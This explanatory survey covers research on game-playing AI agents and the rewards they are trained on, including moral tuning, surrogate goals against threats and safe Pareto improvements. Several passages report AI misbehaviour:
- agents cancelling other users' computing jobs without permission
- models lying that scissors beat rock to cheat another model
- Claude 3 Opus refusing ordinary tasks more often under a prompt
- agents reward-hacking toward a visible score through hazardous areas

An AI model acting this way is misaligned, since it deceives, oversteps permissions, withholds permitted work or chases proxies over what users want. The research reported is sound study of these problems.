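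Agents trained with the final program earned an average of 87.2 in real task reward, compared with 65.6 for a hand-designed reward and 37.3 for one that a language model produced without the tool. With only five training runs each, the advantage over the hand-designed reward could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.8 to 50.3.

Urgun and Gungor got much clearer results in a further test, when they changed how the bonus was split. In the final program, when the cook put an ingredient in the pot, the cook got 4.5 and the supplier got 1.5. Giving all 6 to the cook kept the team's total bonus the same, but the average task reward fell from about 68 to 0.4 because the supplier almost stopped passing ingredients. The same change to the hand-designed reward also reduced its result to 0.4. The cook and supplier split the real reward equally and had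 no conflict of interest, but bonuses that went only to the cook left the supplier with too little reason to help.

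## Language models trained on selfish, shared and moral rewards

Unlike the agents in Cleanup and Harvest, which started training with no habits, language models often cooperate before anyone trains them on a game, because they have learned from human writing and from later training in how to treat people. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this cooperation lasts when each model learns to maximize its own reward. Small open models from several families played repeated games against copies of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models cooperated some of the time at first but drifted toward constant defection during training.

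### Dividing coins

Piche and colleagues also designed Trust-and-Split, a game in which the players can talk. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message and then proposes how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to what they asked for. Both then see the hands and the proposals, which reveals any lie before the next round.

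The pair does best if both tell the truth and the player with the winning hand gets all ten coins. That player earns 100 and the other earns nothing, but each has the winning hand half the time, so both average 50. But in a single round, a player always gains by asking for all ten coins. If both do so, they get five each, which are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other. Each then averages 27.5.

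Models trained on their own reward earned 27.5 each. They told the truth about their hands but then asked for everything. Models trained on the sum of both rewards earned 49.9 each.

Training on the sum makes an agent value the other's reward as much as its own, which is far more than this game requires. A coin is worth 1 to a player with the losing hand and 10 to the other player, so the player with the losing hand would give up its coins if it valued the other's reward at just over a tenth of its own. By the earlier measure of self-interest, it could keep about 90 percent of its own reward and still give them up.

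But any agent that gives up its coins unconditionally is easy to exploit. When models trained on the summed reward played models trained on their own reward, they earned 17.5 and the selfish models earned 50.6. The models trained on the sum would have earned at least 25 by asking for all ten coins with every winning hand, so they apparently asked for too few even when they valued the coins more.

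### Changing how an agent learns

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues developed for small neural networks. Each agent keeps its own reward, but the method changes what the agent learns from its effect on the other player.

In ordinary training, the computer plays the same game several times from the same starting conditions. An agent's advantage in a round is the reward it collects from then on, minus the average in the other plays. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the first agent's advantage in round t with

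C(t) = A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

Here A₁ is the agent's own advantage, A₂ is the other player's, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The number γ is slightly below 1 and gives distant rounds less weight, while β sets the strength of the added term. The agent gets extra credit for actions that help the other player if it has been doing well, and for actions that hurt the other player if it has been doing badly.

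Suppose a generous action lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, and there has been one earlier round. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, the agent gets the following credit.

| Agent's advantage in the earlier round | Trained on its own reward | Trained on the sum | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.43 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | −3.43 |

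An agent trained on the sum of the players' rewards learns to be generous regardless of how the other player has treated it, while an agent trained with Advantage Alignment learns to be generous only after being treated well.

The formula assumes that the other player tends to choose whatever earns it the most reward. If the agent returns good treatment and punishes bad treatment, the other player earns more reward by treating it well. A purely selfish agent that understood this would also reciprocate, so the agent need not care about the other player. During training, though, the added term works much like giving the agent a stake in the other player's reward, with the stake turning negative after the other player treats the agent badly. The agent needs to know the other player's rewards only while it is training.

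The next table shows what each kind of agent earned per round in Trust-and-Split, depending on its opponent.

| Agent's training | Opponent trained on its own reward | Opponent trained on the sum | Opponent trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Sum of rewards | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Suppose two owners each choose one of these training methods, as owners choose contracts for their managers. If the rival's agent cares about the sum, a selfish agent earns slightly more than a caring one, so two caring agents are not an equilibrium. If the rival's agent reciprocates, a reciprocating agent earns the most, so two reciprocating agents are an equilibrium. Two selfish agents are also an equilibrium. Compared with a selfish agent, a reciprocating one earns 1.3 less against a selfish rival and 11.6 more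 against a reciprocating rival. An owner whose agent will meet a mix of the two should therefore choose reciprocity if more than about 10 percent reciprocate.

Two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment failed and ended in selfish play, and the averages include them. If the failed runs earned about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The agents also took some advantage of models trained on the sum, earning 44.9 while those models earned 37.1.

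Piche and colleagues next trained new models to maximize their own reward against a fixed opponent. The models learned to cooperate with an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, but they learned to cheat GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI running with low reasoning effort. Some claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins.

Telling an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two bargaining games. Training with too large a β sometimes led agents to make their own results worse on purpose, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number and so increase the added term. All the successful runs used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a model from 2024. When Piche and colleagues tried another small model, Olmo 3, with the same settings, its output became garbled in all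 three runs.

### Rewards for acting morally

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a utilitarian goal, maximizing the sum of both players' rewards. They also tried a reward based on a moral rule, which penalized the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Some of the strategies the model learned carried over to other simple games.

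The penalty resembles the conditional guilt described earlier, so the model can still defect on defectors. The utilitarian reward gives it no reason to do that. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, write that moral training can encourage cooperation but may make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. We expect this problem mainly with the utilitarian reward.

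Training on moral questions can also change a model's answers to unfamiliar ones. In *MoralReason* (2025), training a model to follow moral rules raised its score for rule-based answers to new kinds of dilemma from about 0.21 to 0.66. But the model gives up nothing when it answers a dilemma, and no other player responds, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would treat an opponent.

### Tuning GPT-4o to be selfish or moral

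Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used worked examples instead of rewards. They tuned one copy of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to be selfish and another to act like homo moralis, which gives some weight (k, here one half) to what would happen if others acted as it does. Each copy trained on 400 prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. Every example had different payoffs and came with step-by-step reasoning that led to the best choice for that kind of player.

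Lu and colleagues then tested both copies on six dilemmas of this kind and on two other games. In the trust game, the first player can invest money, and the second can return some of the proceeds or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the second player rejects the offer.

| Choice | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Moral copy |
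|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates with a defector | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

In the dilemmas, both copies mostly replied to the first player's move as intended. The moral copy did so even in a dilemma where Homo moralis would defect on a cooperator. Mutual cooperation there paid 45 each, while defecting on a cooperator paid 90 and left the cooperator with 10. Players who take turns in the two roles therefore average 50 if the second mover always defects on a cooperator, compared with 45 if both cooperate. As second mover, the moral copy cooperated only 32 percent of the time.

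When the selfish copy moved first in one dilemma, it always cooperated, even though its own stated beliefs about the second player implied that cooperating would earn about 32 and defecting about 52. Lu and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this because cooperating first was the right answer in many of its training examples.

Neither preference carried over well to the other games. A selfish player never returns money in the trust game, but the selfish copy did so more than half the time. Both copies often refused unequal splits. A selfish player would accept anything better than the payoff for refusing, and Lu and colleagues say that homo moralis would accept any offer. The k that best fit all the moral copy's choices was about 0.41, close to the target of 0.5. For the selfish copy, it was 0.17, further from the target of 0 than the original model's 0.05.

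The two copies also set prices in a market with two firms, where the Nash price was 1.47 and the joint monopoly price was 1.93. When the prompt stressed that undercutting wins sales, pairs of moral copies often charged slightly less than 1.47. When it stressed long-run profit, they charged more than 1.47 but less than pairs of selfish copies or of the original GPT-4o did. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may make pricing more competitive.

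The formula implies the opposite. Homo moralis considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and these earnings are highest at the monopoly price. With a k of one half, it should charge about 1.71 in a single round. The formula doesn't include customers. The low prices must have come from something else, perhaps from what GPT-4o associates with being moral. Customers benefited because the copy did not follow its intended preferences. The experiment had only three runs for each pairing and prompt.

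Tuning on these games also changed unrelated behavior, much as learned cheating can spread to other tasks. The tuned models were better than the original at resisting attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers, and they refused fewer harmless requests.

### An imaginary bonus for a language model

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, gave a language model almost the same imaginary bonus as the deluded player in the first section, but only for mutual cooperation. Two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. One was an ordinary learner that updated its strategy after every 20 rounds. The other, called the shaper, updated only after every 100 rounds, so it could learn how its play affected the other's learning.

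When the shaper was given its true payoffs, it taught the other player to keep cooperating while the shaper defected. In the version with the bonus, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoff table so that mutual cooperation seemed to be worth 6 instead of 3, and the pair then cooperated nearly all the time.

| Players | First player's real payoff | Second player's real payoff |
|---|---|---|
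| Two ordinary learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper with true payoffs, ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Shaper with the bonus, ordinary learner | about 3 | 2.86 |

Garcia Segura and colleagues report a score of 5.88 for the shaper with the bonus, which counts mutual cooperation as 6. Nearly all of that score came from mutual cooperation, so the shaper's real payoff was about 3. The bonus lowered the shaper's real payoff by almost 1 per round and raised the other player's by about 2.8. Both did much better than two ordinary learners, but an owner who already had a shaper would lower her payoff by adding the bonus. She might still want the bonus if other players could recognize an exploiter and refuse to deal with it.

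In another version, the shaper's reward was the sum of both payoffs, and it ended up cooperating while the other player defected. With the bonus, the shaper still prefers to defect against a defector, because defecting gives it 1 and cooperating gives it 0. With the sum, cooperating with a defector gives it 4 and mutual defection gives it 2, so it has no reason to punish defection. As in Trust-and-Split, others exploited the agent that cared unconditionally about the total.

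### One agent for everyone or one for each person

A company that owns all the agents in a group can train them on the group's total reward, but agents increasingly work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements using 2026 models. In one of its four simulated settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Either one agent served everyone, or each researcher had an agent that could message the others.

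With Claude Opus 5, the single agent completed work worth 64 percent of the best possible total, and the separate agents managed 30 percent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 percent. Separate agents also did worse than the single agent at merging changes to shared software, booking urgent clinic appointments and placing group orders.

Many of the separate agents' failures were failures to coordinate, not evidence of selfishness. The single agent had everyone's requests in front of it, while the separate agents had to exchange information. As the groups sharing a budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything at all fell from 82 to 25 percent. In group orders, a user's special request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but that agent often paid before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders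 with Opus 5, 73 percent succeeded if they blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 percent if they changed nothing.

Separate agents can do well without a shared goal. In the clinic, each patient's agent had to find an urgent appointment and rebook whoever lost their place. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5 percent of the time, while a single agent succeeded 84.3 percent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then told the separate agents to insist on same-day visits, use what they learned from other callers and book before ending the call. Their success rate rose to 95.3 percent, although each agent still served its own patient. The single agent did not get these instructions, so the comparison does not show that separate agents are better.

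Models also differed in how they treated other users' jobs. When sharing a budget, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank these jobs without permission about four to seven times per session. Opus 5 never did this. Sessions with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total, so leaving other users' jobs alone may have reduced the group's total.

### How stable are a model's preferences?

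Theories of visible preferences assume that a player has preferences that others can see. Backmann and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, in dilemmas with a moral side, such as one in which two companies each decide whether to violate users' privacy to gain an advantage. The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9 percent for Qwen3 to 76.3 percent for GPT-4o mini, and no model was consistent. Models acted less morally in the prisoner's dilemma than when they could contribute part of their money to a common fund, and less morally when low earnings could eliminate them from the game.

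Moral choices also lowered payoffs. When Backmann and colleagues added a moral story to the games, GPT-4o's cooperation rose from 20 to 68 percent, and its payoff fell from 80 to 32 percent of the available range. But the opponents in this comparison either always cooperated or always defected, so cooperating lowered GPT-4o's payoff directly and could not raise it indirectly by changing their behavior.

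How generous a model seems can depend on the experiment. Without a moral story, GPT-4o cooperated only 20 percent of the time in these games, but it almost always cooperated with cooperators in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. Half of the opponents here always defected, but that explains only part of the difference, because a player who simply returned cooperation would still have cooperated about half the time.

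Newer models aren't necessarily more consistent. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including several from 2026, in a game where two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever stops takes three-quarters of it. If nobody stops, the players split the final pot equally. GPT-5.1 always continued, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from the third turn on.

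Saponara and colleagues then tried to measure how much weight each model gives to others' payoffs, using a standard test in which people divide points between themselves and someone else. Reversing the order of the options changed some models' results. GPT-5.4 seemed selfish when it chose for itself but generous when it predicted a participant's choices. On average, a model's score on this test did not predict how it played the game.

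Models did respond when the prompt assigned them a preference. Saponara and colleagues showed each model the choices a real person had made on the test and told it to act accordingly. The more generous the person, the less likely the model was to stop the game early, except on the last turn of a version in which continuing left both players with nothing. But when Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be selfish or moral, it kept cooperating at high rates either way. Saponara and colleagues ran all their models with reasoning switched off, so the models might play differently in normal use. Lu and colleagues found that two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly cooperated in the games where GPT-4o nearly always did.

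## AI negotiators given a substitute goal

A principal could give an AI agent a preference that nobody has. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) proposes this as a protection against extortion. In the paper's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so others can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. If this works, an extortionist will threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still hand over money, but if she refuses, the extortionist makes the sphere rather than killing her.

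Baumann calls the added goal a surrogate goal. People can hardly choose what they care about, but designers could build such a goal into an AI system. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first had the idea in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

### What the substitute saves

Suppose a threatener demands 4 from an AI delegate, which gives in 60 percent of the time and refuses the rest of the time, perhaps because some threats are bluffs. If the delegate refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, losing 1 and destroying something worth 10 to the principal. The principal's expected loss is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, and the threatener's expected gain is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.0.

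Now suppose the delegate wrongly values a worthless token at 10, and the threatener threatens the token instead. The delegate still perceives an expected loss of 6.4, but the principal's expected loss is only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The distortion saves the principal 4 and leaves no one worse off. The threatener's expected gain is still 2.0, so extortion is as rewarding as before.

In most of the earlier cases, a distortion helped by changing how much the other player produced, charged or cooperated. A surrogate goal should leave the threatener's demand and the delegate's willingness to give in unchanged, and change only what gets destroyed if the threat is carried out. For this to work, the delegate must respond to threats against the surrogate goal as it would to threats against the original goal, and the threatener must believe that it will.

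| Target of the threat | Chance the delegate gives in | Threatener's expected gain | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60% | 2.00 | 6.40 |
| Token | 60% | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Token | 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Token | 61% | 2.05 | 2.44 |
| Real | 50% | 1.50 | 7.00 |

If the delegate gave in to token threats only half the time, the threatener would go back to threatening the real target. If it gave in to token and real threats exactly 60 percent of the time each, the threatener would have no reason to prefer either. The principal could break the tie by having the delegate give in slightly more often to token threats. Having it give in less often to real threats would also work, but if a threatener ignored the token, the loss would rise from 6.4 to as much as 7.

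### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a general theory that covers cases where both sides can do damage. In its main example, two countries each want an oil-rich desert, and each appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand it. If only one country has an army, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets −5, so by default both raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war.

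The governments can do better by ordering their delegates not to raise armies and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war.

| What the delegates do | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies | Payoffs the delegates act on without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
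| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same choice and perceive the same payoffs as before. If they would have gone to war, they now make conflicting demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise nothing changes. In the symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the governments don't need to know how often the delegates would make demands.

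Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes nobody worse off. Let Π(G) be the outcome that the delegates reach in a game G. An altered game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every principal i,

Pᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ Pᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty

where Pᵢ is that principal's real payoff. The improvement is safe because it holds however the delegates would have played.

This requires assumptions about the delegates. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action does not change how they play. They also assume that delegates play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent if, once strictly dominated actions are removed, they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs (every payoff v becomes mv + b, with m positive).

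The second assumption is open to doubt because names can matter. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. That seems reasonable for software, but a human delegate might hesitate to start a war but still risk a fine that is supposed to be equally bad.

The orders must also depend on each other, since a country that disarmed alone would get −5. Each government can tell its delegate to play the altered game if the other government has given the same order, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Like managers' contracts, these orders have to be visible. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such orders can support any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium, provided each player's default payoff is at least what it could guarantee itself.

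The same reasoning can help an outsider choose a game for others to play. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), the outsider must choose between two versions of Chicken for Alice and Bob. After a dominated action is removed, one version is equivalent to the other, but with every payoff doubled and then increased by 4, so every outcome is better for both players. The outsider can therefore choose that version without predicting who will back down.

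### Improvements without altered payoffs

It is hard to prove that a delegate acts on altered payoffs, especially if the decision is made in the mind of someone with a stake in the result. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore uses commitments that others can check afterwards. In its example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can claim it by sending its navy or making an announcement. Before acting, each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They have promised to act according to the papers and a public lottery.

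| What the papers say | Payoffs by default | Average payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the new game is equivalent to the old one but never worse for either country. If both papers read "navy", for example, the countries toss a coin to decide whether to fight or share control, for an average payoff of −4 each. Anyone can see whether the countries follow the result of the toss.

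*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers players who have beliefs about how the others will act. Each player submits a computer program that can read the others' code. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, the third is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth 0 to both. If each assistant insists on its principal's favorite slot, both principals get 0. A renegotiating program makes the same demand, but if the demands clash and both programs propose the same better outcome, they switch to it.

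Players prefer programs like this if they are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. They might still disagree about which better outcome to accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, and show that under similar assumptions each player gets at least as much as it would from its worst efficient outcome, which is 1 in this example. But the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, says in a research agenda that this algorithm needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which encourages other players to exploit it.

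Neither version requires anyone to misperceive a payoff, so altering payoffs is only one way to make conflict less destructive without changing anyone's bargaining position.

### How widely such improvements apply

Some games have no safe Pareto improvement. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken get −9 each if neither swerves and 3 each if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Every outcome except the crash is efficient, so a safe Pareto improvement would have to leave those payoffs unchanged. But any rescaling that keeps 5, 3 and 1 the same also keeps −9 the same.

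Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, examined games where players can also destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other or trade with outsiders. Payments help in a version of Chicken where the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede by default, since swerving is always better. The drivers can agree that when the first chooses "dare" on paper and the second chooses "swerve", the second will concede and receive 3 from the first. They then get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With similar arrangements for the other outcomes, each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. If both choose "dare" on paper, they actually crash only five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

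Trading with an outsider can help even in ordinary Chicken. Suppose the drivers agree that if both choose "dare" on paper, they will both swerve and then pay an outsider 12 each. Each still ends up with −9, so they have the same reasons to avoid that outcome. An outsider who thinks it has a 5 percent chance should value this promise at 0.05 × 24 = 1.2. If the outsider pays 1 for it in advance, each driver gains 0.5 whatever happens. The outsider would have to trust the drivers not to secretly agree to avoid "dare". Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that contracts with outsiders make safe Pareto improvements possible in essentially every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

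In tests on randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments between players, produced improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Random payoffs may not resemble those in real negotiations, so these results are better evidence of which methods are more powerful than of how many real disputes they could help with.

### Surrogate goals in language models

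In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published the first experiments on surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumors unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

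The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and instructed the model to adopt one. The second fine-tuned the model to respond to threats of burning money as it had responded to ordinary threats. The third had three steps. The model first checked whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote the message as an ordinary threat, and a fresh copy of the model responded to the rewritten version. The fourth method added training for the rewriting step.

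A fresh copy of the model makes the decision because a copy that has identified the threat as harmless may be less likely to give in. The fresh copy misperceives the threat, even though an earlier step identified it correctly.

Oesterheld and colleagues used 20 answers per scenario to estimate the chance that the model would give in. For each method, they compared responses to surrogate threats with the original model's responses to ordinary threats. They also checked whether the model would start protecting money needlessly, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

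| Method | Match between responses to the two kinds of threat | Change in behavior when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | Over 10 percentage points |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers as usual. This method and fine-tuning both had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt did not hurt GPT-4 on these tests, but it made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of them, mostly because Claude refused to answer more often. With GPT-3.5, the three-step method produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite threats.

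These models are several generations old, and the experiment's instructions partly shaped their normal behavior. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote longer instructions to correct both problems.

The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real business could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but there is no clear equivalent response to burning money. More importantly, nobody in the experiments chose which threat to make, so the results show that a model can treat the two threats alike, but not that threateners would target the substitute instead.

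### Will threateners take the substitute?

A threatener has good reason to doubt a surrogate goal. If a principal could convince others that its delegate cared about the token when it did not, the delegate could ignore every threat against the token and lose nothing. Faked preferences raise the same problem. Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the problem is worse for surrogate goals because people usually judge an agent's goals by its actions, and a well-designed surrogate goal doesn't affect those until someone makes a threat. The agent could prove its sincerity by spending resources on the goal, but that would be wasteful. Baumann hopes that designers can make the goals of advanced AI systems open to inspection.

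If a threatener ignores or disbelieves the surrogate goal, the principal in the example loses 6.4, the same as without the goal. A threatener could also raise the stakes by threatening both targets at once. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as preventing platinum spheres, where larger spheres count as worse. A threatener who wants a bigger threat can then threaten to make a bigger sphere.

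Threateners may also know things that the principal doesn't, which Baumann (2019) models in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Suppose that half of threateners lose 2 instead of 1 when they carry out a threat against the token. They would expect only 1.6 from threatening the token, so they would choose the real target, and the principal's average loss would be 4.4. If the delegate gave in to token threats slightly more than two-thirds of the time, these threateners would switch to the token and the average loss would fall to about 2.7. But the other threateners would then expect about 2.3 instead of 2, which would make extortion more attractive.

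A surrogate goal can also attract threats from people who previously had no way to threaten the principal. Making a platinum sphere is legal, and anyone who has money can burn some. In the example, the principal gains 4 from each deflected threat and loses 2.4 from each new one, so five new threats for every three deflected would cancel the benefit. Baumann therefore recommends a substitute that is about as easy to threaten as the real target and will remain so as circumstances change.

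The principal may also be tempted to bargain harder. Once threats target the token, refusing them does no real harm, so the principal would like the delegate to refuse every time. A threatener who foresaw this would go back to the real target. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda discusses rules against bargaining harder, such as requiring an agent to make the same demands it would make if the other side had rejected the arrangement. It also notes that surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever decides how to respond to threats cares whether they are carried out.

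The delegate itself has an incentive to change its goals, because it really cares about the token and so still perceives an expected loss of 6.4. It could reduce this loss by adopting a second surrogate goal or dropping the first. Yudkowsky thought this defeats the idea. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its goals or, without changing what it values, follow a fixed policy of treating threats against the token as seriously as real ones.

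Safe Pareto improvements are better than the players' default behavior, but a principal might do even better with another strategy. According to the agenda, Oesterheld pointed out this gap in the theory. If everyone believed that a delegate would never give in, no one would gain by threatening it, and the principal would lose nothing. But if a threatener had already committed to carrying out the threat, the principal would lose the full 10. Baumann also warns that threateners might punish agents for adopting a policy of never giving in, and would aim the punishment at what those agents really value. A surrogate goal that leaves threateners as well off as before gives them no reason to do this.

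## Models trained on flawed proxy rewards

Designers would create a surrogate goal on purpose, but ordinary training can also give a model goals that differ from its user's. Developers can't directly measure whether a model does what people want, so they train it on a proxy reward, a stand-in such as a human rating or a passed software test. The model may then learn to score well without doing what people want, which researchers call reward hacking. The cooks in Urgun and Gungor's kitchen did this when they collected bonuses for worthless soup.

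### Which payoff is the real one?

A model trained on a flawed reward misperceives its payoffs only if its real payoff is what its developers and users want. That can differ from both the reward used in training and what the trained model acts as if it values, which can also differ from each other. If the training reward were the real payoff, a coding model that cheated to pass its tests would be judging its payoffs correctly, and if the real payoff were whatever the model acts as if it values, no model could misjudge its payoffs. Even when the real payoff is what developers and users want, the model may be less like a player who misperceives it than like a manager on a bad contract, who knows what the owner wants but works for the bonus.

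In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models move around small grids drawn in text. The models could see a reward, while a separate hidden score measured what the designer wanted. In one grid, the shortest path led through a hazardous area. The models took it whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but only 13.4 on the hidden score.

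Neither the visible reward nor the hidden score shows what a model values. In a test of whether agents resist interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the interruption square for something to collect. In a race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly. This was a poor way to maximize even the visible proxy reward. GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.4, while the Qwen model completed laps and averaged 24.1.

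Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The models' visible scores rose, but their hidden scores did not improve and sometimes fell. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Using larger models or encouraging more exploration did not solve the problem.

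### A bonus for every agreement

Suppose a company trains agents to negotiate for its users and gives them a bonus of 3 for any agreement, because agreements are easy to count. Suppose also that the agents learn to value agreements exactly this way. If talks fail, each user gets 0. Half of the possible deals are worth 3 to each user. The other half are worth 8 to one user and −2 to the other, and each user is equally likely to lose.

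Two accurate agents agree only when a deal helps both users, so half of their talks fail. An agent with the bonus sees a deal worth −2 to its user as worth 1, so two such agents always agree. The table shows the user's average payoff.

| User's agent | Other agent is accurate | Other agent has the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Has the bonus | 1 | 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both users do better if both agents have the bonus, but each would rather have an accurate agent.

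The bonus is also a crude substitute for altruism. An agent that weighted the other user's payoff half as much as its own user's would accept a loss of 2 for its user if the other user gained 8, but not if they gained 1. An agent with the bonus would accept the loss in both cases. Two agents with the bonus would even agree to a deal in which both users lost 2.

If the agents can change the terms, they don't need the bonus. The user who gains 8 could pay the other 5, leaving each with 3. But a hard bargainer could also change the terms to find out how large a loss an agent with the bonus will accept. It could propose terms under which the agent's user loses 5, then 4, and so on. The agent would refuse those but accept a loss of 2, and the hard bargainer's own user would get 8. By using smaller steps, the hard bargainer could push the loss close to 3. Since every copy of the agent has the same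 weakness, anyone who discovered it could use it against the company's other customers.

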